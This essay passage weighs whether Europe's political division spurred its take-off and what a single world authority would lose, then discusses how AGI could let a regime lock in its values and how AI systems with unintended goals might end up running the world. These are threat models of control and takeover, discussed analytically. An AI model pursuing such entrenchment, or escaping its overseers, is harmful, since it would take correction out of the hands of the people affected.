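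The records fit this pattern. In 1750 European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person, and China's collected about 12. Wars were more common in Europe but could be far worse in China. The researchers count five Chinese wars before 1750 that each killed more than five million people, and two European ones, though they warn that all such figures are highly speculative. During the Mongol conquest, between 1223 and 1292, China's population fell by roughly 30 million, to 75 million.

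Such collapses could destroy knowledge as well as lives, because before modern times much technical skill was known only to the people who practised it. Ko and colleagues conjecture that China repeatedly lost knowledge this way, while Europe accumulated it more slowly but with fewer interruptions.

But the comparison does not isolate the effect of unity, because China also faced a more severe threat from its neighbours than Europe did. Some of China's volatility must be due to those neighbours, including the Mongols, whom a divided China would also have had to face.

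### Song China, India and Japan

The Chinese developed gunpowder weapons, movable type and paper money under the Song dynasty, but this doesn't show that a unified empire could be that inventive, because the Song never ruled all of China. They shared the region with the Khitan and Tangut states from the start, and in the 1120s they lost the northern plain to the Jurchen, another people from beyond the frontier. Turchin cites the historian Kenneth Chase, who found that work on gunpowder weapons was feverish when China was divided and came to a standstill when it was united.

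Counting the Song as one state among rivals answers the objection, but it means that China had division, invention and a large commercial economy and still did not industrialise. Defenders can reply that the Mongol conquest ended this period too soon to test the theory. Historians also risk classifying periods as divided or unified according to how inventive they were. The historian Tonio Andrade, whose work Koyama discusses, argues that China was so often divided and at war before 1683 that competition between states cannot explain the early differences in military technology between China and Europe, though he accepts that such competition drove military innovation.

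The Song dynasty also complicates MacAskill's metaphor, since he says Chinese philosophy hardened in that period, when Chinese technology was advancing quickly. Rivalry between states may have encouraged better weapons without doing much to keep moral ideas open to change.

India is a harder case for the thesis. Turchin lists southern India and Southeast Asia among the regions that, like western Europe, were sheltered from the steppe and lacked recurrent large empires, but neither had a comparable take-off. One possible explanation is Mokyr's requirement of a market for ideas larger than any state. Koyama's review suggests that the size of the states also matters. The Greek and Italian city-states grew rich but could not afford to defend themselves against larger neighbours, whereas medieval Europe produced, perhaps for the first time, a lasting system of medium-sized states. Both conditions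 are reasonable, but they come mainly from European history, and Koyama says that Scheidel covers India and the Middle East in much less depth than Europe and China. Until someone tests these conditions on India, they offer an explanation for its lack of a take-off but little independent support for the thesis.

Japan, politically fragmented for centuries, rapidly unified and modernised when Western powers arrived, while centralised China gradually disintegrated. *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* attributes this difference to the new threats, which pushed small states towards centralisation but placed conflicting demands on large ones. A country could evidently gain from competition with foreign states while ending its internal divisions.

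### Coal and colonies

Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, offers a rival account in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He argues that the most advanced parts of China and Europe had similar economies until the late eighteenth century, which counts against any theory that puts the decisive difference a thousand years earlier. He says Britain then overcame the limits of its land by using coal and "ghost acreage", his term for the overseas land that supplied it with goods such as sugar and cotton.

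In Koyama's summary, Scheidel answers that division produced the colonies, as it did the voyages. This may be true, but it makes his thesis difficult to refute, since he can trace almost any proposed cause back to the absence of empire. Coal fits less easily, because the location of its deposits doesn't depend on politics.

Turchin objects to explanations like coal and the nearness of America because Europe had many unique features, and a theory based on one of them cannot be tested elsewhere. Political division occurred in many places, so historians can check whether it usually went with innovation. Turchin thinks it did, in classical Greece and medieval northern Italy among other places. But an explanation that cannot be tested this way may still be true, and coal may have mattered a great deal.

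### What division cost

Frequent war was the greatest harm caused by division. Some of the military spending cancelled out, since a fortress on one side of a border gave the other side a reason to build its own. Turchin treats the elimination of badly run states as part of how competition improved the rest. His example is Poland-Lithuania, where the Poles lost their state when its neighbours partitioned it in the eighteenth century.

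Division also made trade and large public works harder. A merchant crossing Europe paid tolls to one ruler after another, and borders hindered goods as well as the scholars and craftsmen in Delabastita and colleagues' data. China's main rivers run from west to east, so moving bulky goods between north and south was difficult until its rulers built the 1,776-kilometre Grand Canal. Turchin stresses that unification made the canal possible, not the reverse. Rival states would have had to agree on the route, the cost and the tolls, and any of them could have closed its section in wartime.

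If competition among states drove overseas expansion, as Scheidel argues, then anyone who credits division with the gains from empire must also count the harm to people outside Europe. A comparison of European inventions and incomes alone omits that harm. Traders loaded about 12.5 million people onto slave ships in Africa, of whom about 10.7 million reached the Americas alive, according to the database cited in the notes to What We Owe The Future. Unified empires also conquered and enslaved their neighbours, so division was not the sole cause of such crimes.

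### Helpful, and perhaps necessary

Division was clearly not enough to cause a take-off. China was divided for almost 800 of the first 1,800 years AD, and Europe had been divided for more than a millennium before its growth accelerated. For centuries after Rome fell, many parts of western Europe lagged behind the most advanced societies in Asia.

Scheidel's claim that division was necessary is harder to judge, because modern economic growth began only once and then spread. A surviving Roman Empire might have kept the peace across an enormous market with a single currency, and competition among its producers might eventually have led to an industrial revolution. Scheidel thinks it would have behaved more like Byzantium, which controlled its economy and its church and never developed parliaments or public debt. His guess seems better because it is based on a real empire, but one example cannot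 rule out the alternative. Turchin is largely persuaded, but he thinks such counterfactuals require explicit mathematical models, which Scheidel does not use. Koyama finds the emphasis on division "fairly persuasive" and adds that nobody can yet say how much it mattered.

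## What a single world authority would lose

Bostrom describes five ways other states today limit the damage when one state goes wrong. Each has a counterpart in European history.

| What limits a failing state's damage | European example |
|---|---|
| Rivals overtake it | Peter the Great reformed Russia to keep up with its rivals |
| Other states invade or intervene | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost the Second World War and ended after 12 years |
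| People emigrate | Much of Antwerp's elite moved north after Spain took the city in 1585 |
| Foreign knowledge seeps in | Governments recruited craftsmen from more advanced countries |
| Better societies serve as models | Soviet party members lost faith in communism when they saw richer and happier societies |

The German and Soviet examples come from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which takes the Soviet one from the economist Bryan Caplan.

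Bostrom argues that none of these processes would operate in a bad singleton, a world order whose one supreme decision-maker has gone wrong. Rivalry, intervention and emigration would disappear because no other state would exist to compete, intervene or take people in. The example of other societies would be harder to remove completely, since people could still read about earlier societies or compare one province with another, if the singleton let them. But Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes Caplan as saying that the elites of a global totalitarian state would have no direct evidence of a better way of life, and that their state could stagnate "without falling behind".

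Neither Bostrom's note nor MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on how lock-in could happen, cites Jones, Mokyr or Scheidel. The bibliography of *What We Owe The Future* lists Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* and Scheidel's *Escape from Rome*, but nothing by Jones. The link between Europe's states and a future singleton is therefore an analogy that neither group of writers has tested.

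### What AI would add

Losing its rivals would not by itself make a regime permanent. The Qin conquered every other Chinese state and fell 15 years later. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the internal causes of change as well as the external ones. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

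They discuss four reasons why governments have not lasted. One is that foreigners intervene or simply arrive. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave its government a reason to rearm. A world government would face no foreign powers. Leaders also die, and their successors often hold different views. Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AGI systems would not age, and no accident or assassin could destroy one with copies in many places.

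New technology can spread new values, as the printing press spread Protestantism. Finnveden and colleagues think that an already dominant coalition with as many loyal AI systems as it wanted could keep its lead through such changes. Finally, people rebel, but coups often depend on soldiers or police who join in or stand aside, and a regime with automated forces would no longer need their consent. A popular uprising without their help would fail if the regime were powerful enough.

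Removing only one of these causes might add little to the risk of lock-in, which comes mainly from losing all four at once. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A ruler who never grew old would still have to fear generals and neighbouring states.

A regime would also have to keep its purposes fixed. It could store AI minds that understood its founding values in detail and switch on a fresh copy for each hard decision. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Such a regime might leave people considerable freedom. Finnveden and colleagues think it might need only enough surveillance to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving to settle empty parts of space. If people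 couldn't settle there, they would have no way left to escape the regime's rule.

They conclude that an institution like this could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They also assume that engineers will learn to make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. If engineers fail and keep building more powerful systems anyway, the world will probably be run by AI systems with goals nobody intended.

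The regime would not need all this technology on its first day. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can count on only 10 years in power. They use those years to secure another 20, then use those to secure another 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders had a 10 percent chance of losing power in each stage. They would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, which would cover more than 10,000 years. If the risk instead started at 10 percent and halved at each stage, they would have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. The danger therefore depends on whether each period in power makes the next one more secure, and better surveillance and more loyal AI systems would probably have that effect.

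MacAskill also thinks a dictator might eventually need no surveillance, because the regime could design the next generation, most of whom would probably be AI, to endorse it. If nobody wanted to leave, the freedom to do so would no longer protect dissent.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal minds would have stable values. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values still change. Software doesn't age, but it also changes and rots. Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that a regime could reset its AI systems, but they are less confident about preventing drift than about preserving information. Hanson's objection is stronger against a regime lasting trillions of years than against one lasting a few thousand, and the shorter one would still be bad.

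Goldstein and Salib (2026) object in *Liberalism Forever* that the argument requires an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and no such institution has ever existed. They see no obvious path to one if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, where elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all work against it. MacAskill expects a path to open if AI rapidly speeds up its own development, because a small lead could then become a decisive one. Finnveden and colleagues note that a world government has not been technologically feasible for long, so its absence so far is weak evidence about whether one will emerge.

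### When a single exception is enough

A simple calculation shows how division can protect an idea. The numbers are again only an illustration. Suppose that each of N states suppresses the idea with probability 0.9, and that each decides independently. The idea dies only if every state suppresses it, so

chance that the idea survives somewhere = 1 − 0.9ᴺ

With one state, the idea survives 10 percent of the time. With 10 states that are each just as repressive, it survives 65 percent of the time, and with 50 it survives 99.5 percent of the time. This illustrates Mokyr's point that dissent can survive even if no state is generally tolerant.

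The result depends heavily on the states deciding independently. If there is also a 50 percent chance that they all suppress the idea together, its chance of survival can never exceed 50 percent, however many states there are, and with 10 states it falls to 33 percent. Most Italian rulers cooperated in this way against heresy during the Counter-Reformation. Catharism, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, fared worse. MacAskill recounts that Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against it in 1209, which killed about 200,000 Cathars, and that the sect had disappeared across Europe by 1350, when the continent was far more divided than it later became.

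States can also reach the same decision without a common authority such as the pope to organise them. Assadi points out that very different countries have similar rules on human cloning, and cites Hanson's suggestion that national elites might merge into a global one that worked somewhat like a world government. Bostrom would even count a set of values accepted by all sufficiently advanced societies as a singleton. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how many independent chances an idea has.

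By the same arithmetic, division is more dangerous when a single exception is enough to cause a disaster. If a world authority and each of ten independent states would have a 90 percent chance of refraining from building a dangerous technology, the chance that all ten states refrain is only 35 percent. A 50 percent chance of a binding agreement to refrain would raise that to 67 percent. Without an agreement, the chance would probably be below 35 percent, because a state has more reason to build the technology if it fears that others will.

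Bostrom thinks a singleton might be good mainly because it could solve problems like this. He argues that it could prevent arms races, which are costly even without war, and a race to colonise space that used up shared resources. A singleton set up in advance might also stop one state or small group from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it to harm everyone else. He adds that creating a singleton by force could be very dangerous, but that in some situations trying to prevent one could be too.

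### Futures that nobody chose

Bostrom also worries that evolution could lead to a terrible outcome, and thinks a singleton could prevent this by changing which traits succeed. Assadi, who examines the problem at length, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

The spread of farming is the main historical example of competition leaving people worse off. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farmland fed more people, and larger populations tended to win the fights over land, so hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. In the future, digital minds that competed for work might evolve to be more focused or more afraid of failure, and lose traits that did not help them compete. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being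 conscious.

This possibility weakens the more hopeful versions of the European thesis. Kant expected competition to make selfish rulers concede liberty. If Assadi is right, competition favours whatever works best under the conditions of the time, which may not always be liberty.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, namely a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, then

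P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

Each probability after the first applies only if the earlier conditions have failed to appear, and the formula leaves out extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI. Assadi does not argue for particular figures, but someone who gave each condition a 50 percent chance would have to accept at least a 12.5 percent chance of an evolutionary future.

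A singleton is thus only one possible remedy. Countries have jointly limited the use of CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing by drawing lots for numbered locations and moving to the next one each day. They enforced the system themselves. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination may be wiser than promoting a world government, which could become a tyranny.

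States would find it harder than the fishers did to check that others were keeping their agreements. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament but secretly gave false results. The winning program could let a state pass off an object with very little fissile material as a nuclear weapon and get credit for dismantling it.

Hanson thinks MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* conflates two ways values could stop changing. A power with stable values could take over the world, or decentralised competition could settle on the values that compete best. Measures against one can increase the risk of the other. To keep competition from deciding the future, MacAskill favours a long period of reflection before any irreversible step, and suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that an authority strong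 enough to enforce such measures might become the power that takes over. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulation than under competition.

MacAskill recognises a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson's warning still applies to those institutions, because somebody has to enforce them. But his warning gives no reason to expect that the values that compete best will be good.

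### A divided world could freeze too

Defence dominance means that holding territory is much easier than taking it. Assadi treats it as a possible safeguard, because a society that nobody can conquer can safely ignore competition. Before ocean navigation improved, distance protected the hunter-gatherers of remote islands, perhaps including the Andamans, from conquest.

MacAskill points out in the Forethought essay that the same condition could fix the distribution of power indefinitely. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers learned to overcome them, but space might favour defenders permanently. If star systems are easy to defend, the groups that are strongest or richest when settlement begins could keep their share for as long as they liked. Each power could also use AGI to enforce its own constitution at home, so lock-in would not require a world government.

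Such a world would be multipolar, with several independent top-level powers, but Bostrom's protective processes would work badly in it. Nobody could successfully invade a cruel state, and a stagnant one would have little to fear from falling behind. Emigration, foreign knowledge and foreign example would help only where governments let people and information across their borders. An idea that one power suppressed could survive under another but never return to the first. Division would still preserve variety, but it would do much less to correct bad states.

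### Whether a singleton could correct itself

Bostrom says a singleton could contain many groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it did. A superintelligent machine might rule almost invisibly and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. If a good singleton kept different societies in different regions, people would still have somewhere else to go and other ways of life to learn from.

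Under a single world authority, regional variety would protect dissent only if something prevented the authority from abolishing that variety. In China's age of the Hundred Schools, a ruler who disliked a philosopher could not stop a neighbouring court from employing him. A singleton could stop every region from employing him, and a bad one would have little reason not to.

Goldstein and Salib have the most developed account of what that might be. They defend a combination of markets and democratic government, including separate branches of government and individual rights. They argue that democracy can correct mistakes even when voters are badly informed, because voters need only notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. The losers accept the result because they expect another chance. In markets, firms that innovate replace firms that stagnate. They think democracy's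 ability to correct errors will matter more in the far future, when policy is more uncertain and very long-lived rulers could entrench bad decisions. They imagine a federation across many planets, some of which largely govern themselves, with looser rules at each broader level.

None of these correctives requires a foreign country, so a democratic world republic could have them all. But its voters could not look to another country to see whether they could be better off. They would have to compare regions, or the present with the past. Elections would also work only as long as the people who controlled the armed forces respected the results. If AI systems ran those forces, whether elections worked would depend largely on whom the systems obeyed.

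Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy would have to change. AI systems are cheap to copy, so if each one had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election. They suggest capping the share of votes that AI systems hold, or taking some decisions out of ordinary lawmaking. Separate countries could try different versions of these rules and copy the ones that worked. A world republic would have to arrange such trials among its own regions.
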